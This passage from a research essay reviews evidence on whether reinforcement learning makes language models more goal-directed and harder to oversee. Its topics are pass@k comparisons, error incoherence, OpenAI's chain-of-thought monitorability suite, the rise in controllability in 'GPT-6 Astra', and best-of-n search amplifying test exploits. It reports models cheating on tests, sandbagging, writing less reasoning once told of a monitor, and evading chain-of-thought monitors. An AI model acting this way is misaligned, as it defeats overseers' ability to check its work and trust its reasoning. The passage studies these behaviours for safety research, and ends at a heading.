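| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
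| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions probabilities typical of its own likelier responses. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, however, solved problems that their base models couldn't.

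The training algorithm may explain why models lose rare solutions. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. In the other groups every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem, while updates from other problems still change its behaviour. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on such problems, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them preserved the rare solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off of the same kind on a newer 14-billion-parameter model, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

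One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Of the 25 hardest problems that each model solved on one benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. But Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on an automated judge, so neither check is decisive. The coding results are harder to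 dismiss as guesswork, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Wen and colleagues also prove that the training favours correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning leads to a rewarded answer more often than faulty reasoning does. A flawed test can break that condition, as in the earlier coding example, where only the exploit passed.

Tool use may be different, because an agent can learn something in one step that it needs for the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, it must first search for the director's name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five questions that the base model couldn't, but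 it no longer solved one that the base model had.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training adds abilities on tasks that need one search to build on another, but too few results changed to support this. The model gained five of these questions and lost one, and a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time if each change were a coin toss. It also gained five and lost one on questions whose two searches were independent, so the gain doesn't look specific to sequential searching. Combining both kinds of question gives ten gained and two lost. A split at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, which is some evidence that training on tool use does add abilities. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached".

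If Yue and colleagues are right that the training only makes the base model's existing behaviors more likely, that would count against the idea that reinforcement learning creates goals from nothing, but it would not show that goal-directedness changes little. Goal-directedness concerns what a model usually does, while pass@k at large *k* measures what it can do at least once in *k* attempts. With enough attempts, a base model that looks for a way to cheat 1% of the time and a trained model that does so 60% of the time would both score almost perfectly on "can cheat". But a user who gives an agent one task would face a 1% chance of this behavior from the base model and a 60% chance from the trained one.

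The results also come mostly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, and suggested that practice on tasks that take many steps in an environment might help. Developers have since moved towards that kind of training.

### Failures that don't pursue anything

The most direct evidence against rising goal-directedness concerns how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a model that is simply confused should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting error into two parts:

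error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

On coding tasks, they scored each unit test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model's code fails a given test on every attempt, the error is 1, all of it from bias, so the incoherence is 0. If the code fails that test on half of the attempts, the error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so the incoherence is 0.5.

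The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer half was still more incoherent than the shorter half, though about as accurate.

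When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One possible explanation for why longer reasoning still goes with more incoherence is that models reason longer when they have already gone wrong. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence, but agents often can't do this because they can't undo their actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or got worse with size, though this trend was noisy.

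Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, MIRI's picture of an agent that keeps working around every obstacle fits current models poorly, at least when they fail. But industrial accidents can still kill people, and an overseer may find an agent that wrecks a database for no consistent reason harder to anticipate than one with a plan.

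The measure also has trouble with failures that are rare but deliberate. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one attempt out of ten, always for the same reason and in the same way. If it is scored like the unit tests, its error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance. Its incoherence is therefore 0.9, which would make it look like a hot mess. High incoherence shows that the model doesn't fail every time, but not whether it was pursuing a goal when it failed.

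The study by Hägele and colleagues compares tasks, budgets and model sizes, but doesn't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Successive checkpoints of a single model, such as OLMo-3, are better suited to measuring the effect of that training. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring on their tasks was sound. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to make up most of the total as models improve, because a capable model would reliably do whatever earns the flawed reward. Their experiments didn't test that situation, which is where Byrnes expects trouble.

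## Whether reinforcement learning has made reasoning harder to monitor

The best way to measure how reinforcement learning affects monitorability is to test one model at several points in its training. Differences between two released models are harder to attribute to reinforcement learning, because the newer model has usually learned from different text and may differ in size or architecture. Researchers have published both kinds of comparison since December 2025. Within single training runs, monitorability mostly rose at first and then levelled off, but it was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

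### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations. The company published the work on 18 December 2025 with a summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The suite contains three types of test:

- An intervention evaluation changes the model's input in some runs, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In one of them the model diagnoses patients, and the changed version of each case adds the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.
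- A process evaluation uses maths or physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts list the theorems that each route needs. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those routes in the reasoning.
- An outcome-property evaluation asks the monitor to predict something that researchers can check separately. For instance, if the tests pass on a coding task that nobody could do honestly, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of that in the reasoning.

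The suite uses the product score described earlier because Guan and colleagues needed a score that stays comparable when a model's behaviour changes during training. A common alternative, the F1 score, combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If half of 10,000 attempts cheat, F1 is 0.99. If training cuts cheating to 1% of attempts, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 cheating attempts but also flags 99 honest ones, and F1 falls to 0.66 even though neither the monitor nor the reasoning has got worse. The product score is 0.98 in both cases.

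Intervention evaluations need to adjust the monitor's sensitivity score because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks answer B in 25% of runs without a hint and in 85% of runs with one. As in the diagnosis tests by Bürger and colleagues, at least (85 − 25) / 85, or about 71%, of the B answers in the hinted runs must be due to the hint, so a monitor that flags that share of them gets a sensitivity score of 1. If it flags only 50%, it scores 0.50 / 0.706, or about 0.71. If it also correctly passes 90% of the runs it should not flag, its final score is 0.71 × 0.90, or about 0.64.

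This standard is lenient. If the model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random among four options, the hint causes 80 of every 85 answers that match it. A monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get a perfect score.

### Two frontier training runs

Guan and colleagues applied the suite to successive versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max during OpenAI's frontier training runs. In both runs the average score rose considerably at the start and then mostly stayed level, although the Codex Max score dropped noticeably in the middle of training. The scores largely followed how much reasoning the model was writing. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using.

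During the o3 run, scores did fall on three of the simpler intervention tests. Two added hints to multiple-choice questions from the GPQA and DAFT datasets, and the researchers attributed these falls to the model writing less reasoning on those questions. The third tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model was told in its instructions that showing advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects would stop its deployment, and the monitor had to detect whether this made it answer wrongly.

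The sandbagging result was a statistical mistake. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced it to how they had chosen which questions to count. They had run each question 30 times with the warning and 30 times without it, and kept every question on which wrong answers were more common with the warning. But if the warning has no effect, about half of the questions will still meet that criterion by chance. This lowers the monitor's score, because it is marked wrong for failing to find an influence that isn't there.

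Their new method uses 60% of the runs to choose questions with a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, too few to report a score. The o3 checkpoints had mostly stopped sandbagging, and under the old method this improvement in behaviour had looked like a loss of monitorability.

A steady score is reassuring only if the evaluation suite would have detected a decline. To check this, Guan and colleagues trained models about the size of o4-mini to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and kept falling after its output length had stabilized. They penalized another model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking, and its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations.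 They suspect the topics seldom came up during training. The suite can therefore detect a general loss of monitorability, but it could miss a narrow one that none of its evaluations covers.

The result is also based on only two runs, both at OpenAI. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, is an OpenAI model too, and may have interpreted the company's other models more easily because their writing resembles its own. That would affect comparisons with other developers' models more than the trend within a run, since the same monitor read every version.

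Guan and colleagues did not expect the trend to hold indefinitely. Any limit on length encourages a model to compress its text, as in the earlier length-penalty experiments. Random variation in the training updates could make the wording drift. Korbak expects that heavy reinforcement learning might move reasoning away from legible English even without a length limit. He says models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

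### Early gains that depend on the training tasks

Xiong and colleagues studied the early rise in more detail, using two small open models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters) that could already reason at length. They trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They trained copies of each model on different sets of tasks, which let them separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

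The table gives the change in the product score, averaged over both models and over tests on science, code and general knowledge. Instruction-following tasks require the model's response to satisfy stated constraints.

| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
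| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on each set of tasks improved monitorability early on, on average, and most of the gain came in the first 300 steps. The early figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared a single starting measurement with the best of several noisy later ones, which is likely to be high partly by chance. The averages also include some losses. When the researchers trained the larger model only on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and significantly on the code and sandbagging tests.

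Training on instruction-following also helped when it came later. Xiong and colleagues trained the models for 600 steps on everything else, then 600 on instruction-following alone. The smaller model's best score was 0.566 with this schedule, compared with 0.500 when it trained on everything at once and 0.420 without instruction-following. For the larger model, the figures were 0.639, 0.633 and 0.542. But the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so some of the small advantage over mixed training may come from the extra steps.

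Greater ability does not fully explain the gains in monitorability. Scores on ordinary tasks rose under nearly every training set, but ability was only weakly related to monitorability, and in some subjects the more capable checkpoints were less monitorable. Allowing longer responses during training improved performance but seemed to reduce the gain in monitorability. Training on very hard problems barely improved monitorability.

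Xiong and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause. Higher monitorability was associated with less varied responses and with more attention from the reasoning and the answer to the prompt, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Most of their tests ask whether a monitor can detect the influence of a hint, and a model that attends more closely to its prompt may mention the hint more often, even if its answer depends no more on its written reasoning. The early gain is therefore real for this kind of monitoring, but it is weaker evidence that training made the models' reasoning a better guide to their decisions in general.

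### Models that could not control their reasoning

All these tests measure what a model reveals when it has no particular reason to hide anything. To estimate how well a model could hide something, researchers measure its chain-of-thought controllability, or how often it can change its reasoning when told to. In March 2026 OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

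OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports control scores ranging from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Among open models, the larger ones had somewhat more control.

OpenAI also tested a version of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive points while it learned maths by reinforcement learning. Its controllability fell by more than 90%. This comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning and suggests that the training made the model's reasoning harder to disguise. But the model was small, and its reinforcement learning covered only maths. Such narrow training might make a model worse at following instructions in general. If so, we could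 infer little from the drop about frontier models that are also trained to follow instructions.

Two other results from the same period suggested that low controllability might not last. GPT-5.1 had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports a suggestion that this was due to adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how long it reasons. A model that learns to control the length of its reasoning might also get better at controlling its other properties, but nobody had tested this.

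Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) then showed that a small amount of fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. He fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples, or fewer than 300,000 tokens, of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. Average controllability on CoT-Control, whose tasks differed from the training examples, rose from 2.9% to a still low 8.8%. A developer could therefore increase a model's control unintentionally if a much larger training run included similar examples.

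How much controllability matters for monitoring is less clear. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares 12 models on controllability and on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. How strongly the two were related depended on the instruction the models had to follow and on the evaluation. A high controllability score shows that a model can shape its reasoning when told to, but it doesn't show whether the model hides misbehaviour.

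### The reversal in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a large rise in controllability. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the share that followed the instruction was as follows:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
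| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra separately and found that it followed such instructions on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In both sets of tests, control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

Monitorability also fell. OpenAI ran its evaluation suite with Sol as the monitor and found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more often wrote almost nothing. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

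It did not close on two of them, one on destructive actions and the other on diagnoses that include the patient's opinion. On both, Astra's answers shifted when the researchers changed the input, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra also described its cheating in milder terms than Sol did. OpenAI calls this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, the tendency Pachocki warned about, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

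Astra's actions, however, were easier to interpret than Sol's. A monitor that saw only the actions and final answers scored consistently higher on Astra. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's answers acknowledged more often that it had used a hint or the patient's opinion. But in one test of hidden data theft, the monitor scored higher on Astra only because Astra hid the theft less skilfully. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

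OpenAI also tested monitoring when a model has a reason to hide, in one test by telling Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when nobody mentioned monitoring. When Astra learned that such a monitor was present, it wrote substantially less and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share, although nobody had asked it to avoid detection. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

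Awareness did not have this effect everywhere. When the researchers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, mentioning the monitor made little difference to how often the monitor caught the sandbagging. When they explicitly told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of the wider monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught only 2.1% on the programming tasks, even though it could see the model's actions. Deliberately wrong answers look much like honest mistakes, so an overseer has little else to go on when the reasoning doesn't reveal the sandbagging.

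The decoy result is more worrying for everyday oversight than the sandbagging result, because it shows a change in Astra's reasoning that nobody requested. The sandbagging result shows what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence is of this kind. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in a code. The researchers gave it maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on ordinary software tasks. They chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that it could not solve them without writing. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with the full record always noticed. The necessity argument therefore still held for Astra on tasks that need written reasoning.

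Fewer tasks need written reasoning, however. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra's time horizon on competition maths without written reasoning is 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate too high. It also found that Astra's writing is more compressed than Sol's and has more unclear phrases, although a reader can generally understand it. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

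OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have continued the decline. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests", and adds that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Without the rates, the size of the change is unclear.

### Why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

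Pachocki blames the decline on the need to supervise agents' messages, models' growing ability to do things without written reasoning, and their growing skill at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. He attributes the second cause to improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. That part of the decline could have happened even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing.

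Most of the Astra results compare two finished models, which makes it hard to separate these causes. The o3 and Codex Max runs, the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained, and the OLMo-3 run each show changes during reinforcement learning, with architecture and pretraining fixed. OpenAI reports one such result for Astra, whose controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning contributed, but it concerns control of the reasoning, and OpenAI does not report how Astra's monitorability changed over the same run.

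#### General capability

OpenAI found that the changes in controllability accompanied growth in what the model could do without written reasoning. Plausibly, a model that can work out an answer internally doesn't need its chain of thought to do so, and can use it to write whatever it is told to. The same ability would explain the shorter reasoning, which accounts for most of the fall in monitorability.

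But a correlation doesn't show which came first, and pretraining may not be the only source of the ability to reason without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to do more reasoning this way, especially if the training favours short reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found a weak relation between this ability and monitorability, but that is only a mild objection to the proposed link. Models with at most 4 billion parameters can do little reasoning without writing it out, and the link might appear only in much larger models.

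#### More reinforcement learning, or different reinforcement learning

Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, so the amount of such training is probably not the main cause of the rise seen elsewhere. The two runs rewarded different things. OLMo-3 was trained only on maths, whereas an agent like Astra also has to follow instructions, use tools and write messages that a grader scores, and it may carry those habits into its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment makes this more credible, because a few hundred examples were enough to triple controllability on other tasks.

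OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, so an accident of the kind it disclosed for earlier models is an unlikely explanation. It has not ruled out indirect pressure from grading messages and answers, and Pachocki's remark about the blurred boundary suggests that this pressure has grown. If indirect pressure is the cause, the rewards matter more than the number of training steps, as some researchers argue, but nobody has published an experiment that varies the rewards at Astra's scale.

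#### Architecture

Recurrent depth could reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning, so the unconfirmed claim that Astra uses it drew attention. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* complains that some people read too much into the claim. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the difference in controllability. The figures partly support OpenAI. Controllability had already risen more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol, so a change specific to Astra could explain only the later part of the rise.

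A subsequent OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra seems to give architecture a larger role. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study attributes the loss of transparency to architectural decisions, training methods, the wish to save computation, and growing capability. This may be consistent with the system card, which dismisses architecture only as a cause of greater *controllability*. Architecture could still make a model's reasoning less informative by letting the model do more without text. But a magazine's summary is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

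Inc. Russia also reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. If so, the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is a poor measure of the danger, and the direct measurements of monitorability deserve more weight.

#### Text about monitoring

Newer models may also have learned from their training text that developers read chains of thought, because researchers have published a lot about this practice since 2024. OpenAI doesn't mention this possibility when it discusses the causes of Astra's controllability. Text alone can make a model's reasoning less open, as it did when the invented documents taught GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects, although those documents described both the concealment and the monitor.

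This explanation would fit the decoy test, in which Astra wrote less once it had information about the monitor. It fits the sandbagging test less well, because the same information made little difference there. It also doesn't easily explain why controllability rose during reinforcement learning, after the model had already read the text. Reinforcement learning might have taught the model to use what it had read, but then the text would be only part of the cause.

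#### What would separate the explanations

OpenAI could distinguish some of these causes by testing Astra as it tested o3, running the monitorability suite on versions saved throughout reinforcement learning. If the earliest versions were already much less monitorable than Sol was at the same stage, pretraining or architecture would be the more likely cause. If Astra started out about as monitorable as Sol and then fell behind, reinforcement learning would be more likely. OpenAI could also train two copies for equally long, grading only one on its messages, to see whether the rewards were responsible.

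## What longer reasoning and search at inference time add

Giving a model more computation when it runs can change what it does without further training. Researchers can then compare the same weights with a little computation and with a lot, so training can't explain the difference. The effect on oversight depends on where the computation goes. Longer reasoning produces text, search produces attempts that the system mostly discards, and recurrent depth produces internal states that nobody can yet read reliably.

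### Longer reasoning from the same model

Guan and colleagues ran their monitorability suite at several levels of reasoning effort and at several points in training. According to OpenAI's summary, models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. This is probably because a longer chain of thought records more of the steps behind the answer. The result fits OpenAI's later finding that shorter reasoning accounted for most of the fall in Astra's monitorability.

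Longer reasoning helps a monitor only if the added text is about the behaviour being monitored. Monitorability was high for most kinds of behaviour but very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that the model is trying to please the user.

The researchers also tried to get more reasoning out of a model after it had answered, by keeping its original reasoning in context and asking a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Averaged over o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, this improved monitorability, especially when the first answer had involved little reasoning. Asking repeatedly improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's reply to the follow-up question, so the new reasoning revealed more than the reply did. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and none of the four models had nearly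 as much control over its reasoning as Astra.

A developer can use the extra computation for the monitor instead. A monitor's predictions about o4-mini improved faster as it reasoned for longer if it could read o4-mini's chain of thought than if it could read only the actions and answer.

Besides affecting what an overseer can learn, longer reasoning lets a model complete harder tasks. That doesn't necessarily make the model pursue a wrong goal more consistently, because Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less coherent as reasoning got longer.

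### Paying for readable reasoning

A large model does more computation for each token than a small one, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Guan and colleagues asked whether a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a small one that reasons at length. They trained a family of models that differed by a factor of 100 in pretraining computation and gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding. They ran each model at many levels of effort, then compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests.

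A smaller model at higher effort could match a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor, but this can require more computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters uses about as much computation to write 5,000 tokens as one with 100 billion parameters uses to write 1,000. If the smaller model needed 10,000 tokens to match the larger one's accuracy, the developer would use about twice the computation and get ten times as much reasoning to read.

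That extra computation is a monitorability tax. The tax can also be a loss of capability, because a large model given the same larger budget could reason for longer and end up slightly more accurate than the small one. In OpenAI's comparison, choosing the small model meant slightly less capability but much more monitorability.

The evidence for the trade is weaker than the idea deserves. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier. They measured capability on the same kinds of tasks they trained on, so the small models might compare less well on unfamiliar work. The monitor read the actions and answers as well as the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reasoning text. The calculation also leaves out waiting time, which matters to a user when one model writes ten times as much as another.

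The trade also works only for tasks that a smaller model can do. For the hardest tasks, a developer would have to give up the capability entirely.

### Choosing among many attempts

The simplest form of search is best-of-n sampling. The model makes n independent attempts, a program scores them, and the system delivers the one with the highest score. The delivered answers therefore differ from what the model would usually write. Researchers measure that shift with the KL divergence, which here is the average logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes each answer it delivers. For best-of-n, the shift is at most

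log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 attempts, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a typical selected answer is at most about six times as likely as it was before selection. With 1,000 attempts, the bound is 5.91 nats, or a factor of about 370.

Many papers had used this formula as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With enough attempts, the system almost always delivers the better answer, but this at most doubles that answer's probability. The true shift therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when every possible answer is individually very unlikely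 and no two get the same score.

Search can only return an answer that the model writes in one of its n attempts, so selection can multiply that answer's probability by at most n. With n at 64 or 1,000, a rare behaviour that scores well can still become much more common.

### How search turns a rare exploit into a common one

Take an invented coding task that is too hard for the model. Each attempt solves it honestly with a probability of 0.1%, exploits the tests with a probability of 2%, and otherwise fails. The system makes n independent attempts and delivers one at random from those that pass. The chance that it delivers an exploit is the chance that anything passes, multiplied by the exploits' share of the passes:

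P(exploit) = (0.02 / 0.021) × [1 − (1 − 0.021)^n]

With one attempt, the user receives an exploit 2% of the time. With 64 attempts, at least one passes 74% of the time, and about 95% of the passes are exploits, so the user receives an exploit in about 71% of cases and an honest solution in under 4%. The model's weights are unchanged, and the shift from the base model is about 2.3 nats, well within the bound of 3.2.

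If we add a monitor that removes 95% of exploits and no honest work, undetected exploits occur in 0.1% of attempts, the same rate as honest solutions.

| Attempts | Exploit delivered, no monitor | Exploit delivered, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 27% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 71% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 43% |

The monitor cuts delivered exploits by a factor of 20 for a single attempt, about 12 for 64 attempts and only about 2 for 1,000. The reduction shrinks even though the monitor is no less accurate on each attempt, because the system keeps sampling until a solution passes both the tests and the monitor, which selects for exploits the monitor misses. The monitor still helps at 1,000 attempts, where the user receives an honest solution 43% of the time, compared with under 5% without the monitor.

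These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching each exploit. If all the exploits of a given task look alike, the monitor may catch all of them on 95% of tasks and none on the other 5%. The user would then receive an exploit in only about 5% of cases at 1,000 attempts. Real monitors presumably fall between these two extremes. If exploits score higher than honest work, choosing the attempt with the highest score could give the user an exploit more often than choosing at random.

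An overseer who reads only the delivered answer would also miss the best evidence that the tests can be exploited, which is in the rejected attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the monitor removes 19 exploits on average before the system delivers an answer. A developer who keeps the rejected attempts would learn of the flaw and could stop the search to repair the tests.

To the user, a system that keeps trying until the tests pass looks much like a model that reinforcement learning has made persistent. But the system's persistence comes from a few lines of ordinary code around the model, which a developer can read and switch off. The developer loses this advantage if they then train a model on the attempts that passed, as some do to build reasoning models. In the example, about 95% of that training data would be exploits.

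### Reward hacking without training

Very low success rates like the one in the example do occur. On some problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the model produced a correct solution in at most 1% of attempts. On two maths benchmarks without an automatic checker, the attempts included a correct answer to almost every problem, but majority voting and reward models stopped getting better at finding it before the number of attempts reached 100.

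Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the checker accepts wrong answers. They let models retry programming problems until the code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that code with a much larger set of hidden tests. Extra attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct, which is under 5% in the invented example. This share was lower for weaker models, so some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero. Most of the wrong programs that passed presumably had bugs the tests missed rather than deliberate cheats, but selection by a flawed test favours both.

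Scores from a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, have a similar weakness. The top scorer among many attempts is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Past some number of attempts, the score can keep rising while the true quality falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this inference-time reward hacking and describe it as inevitable, but their theorem shows only that true quality changes direction at most once as the number of attempts grows. Quality may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the score relates to it.

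One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the highest-scoring responses. With best-of-n, which picks the response with the highest score, true quality rose at first and then fell as the number of attempts grew. A more cautious rule picks at random but favours high scores. Even when just the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, this rule did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly 50 attempts onwards. True quality also peaked and then fell in some runs that used reward models trained on noisy preferences. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

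Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the peak, so that a developer can stop there. The method needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. A developer can get these quality ratings from a slower, better judge when the problem is style or helpfulness, but not when it is an exploit that nobody has noticed.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of search with training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, on matters such as share trading and bankruptcy, as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model, which was not told to look for loopholes, proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the outcomes and scored them.

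| Method, with the same number of attempts | Known loopholes found | Found by the first strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples, weights frozen | 53.75% | 33.75% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts, weights frozen | 53.44% | 43.44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 44.37% |

Sampling from the unchanged model found nearly nine-tenths as many of the known loopholes as reinforcement learning did. Liu and colleagues stress the advantage of training, which is real in their data, but with only 32 sets of rules the gap amounts to two or three sets' worth. Their measure also counts a loophole as found if any strategy in the run exploits it, so, like pass@k at large k, it doesn't show how often the finished model would exploit a rule in a single attempt.

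### Tree search and evolutionary search

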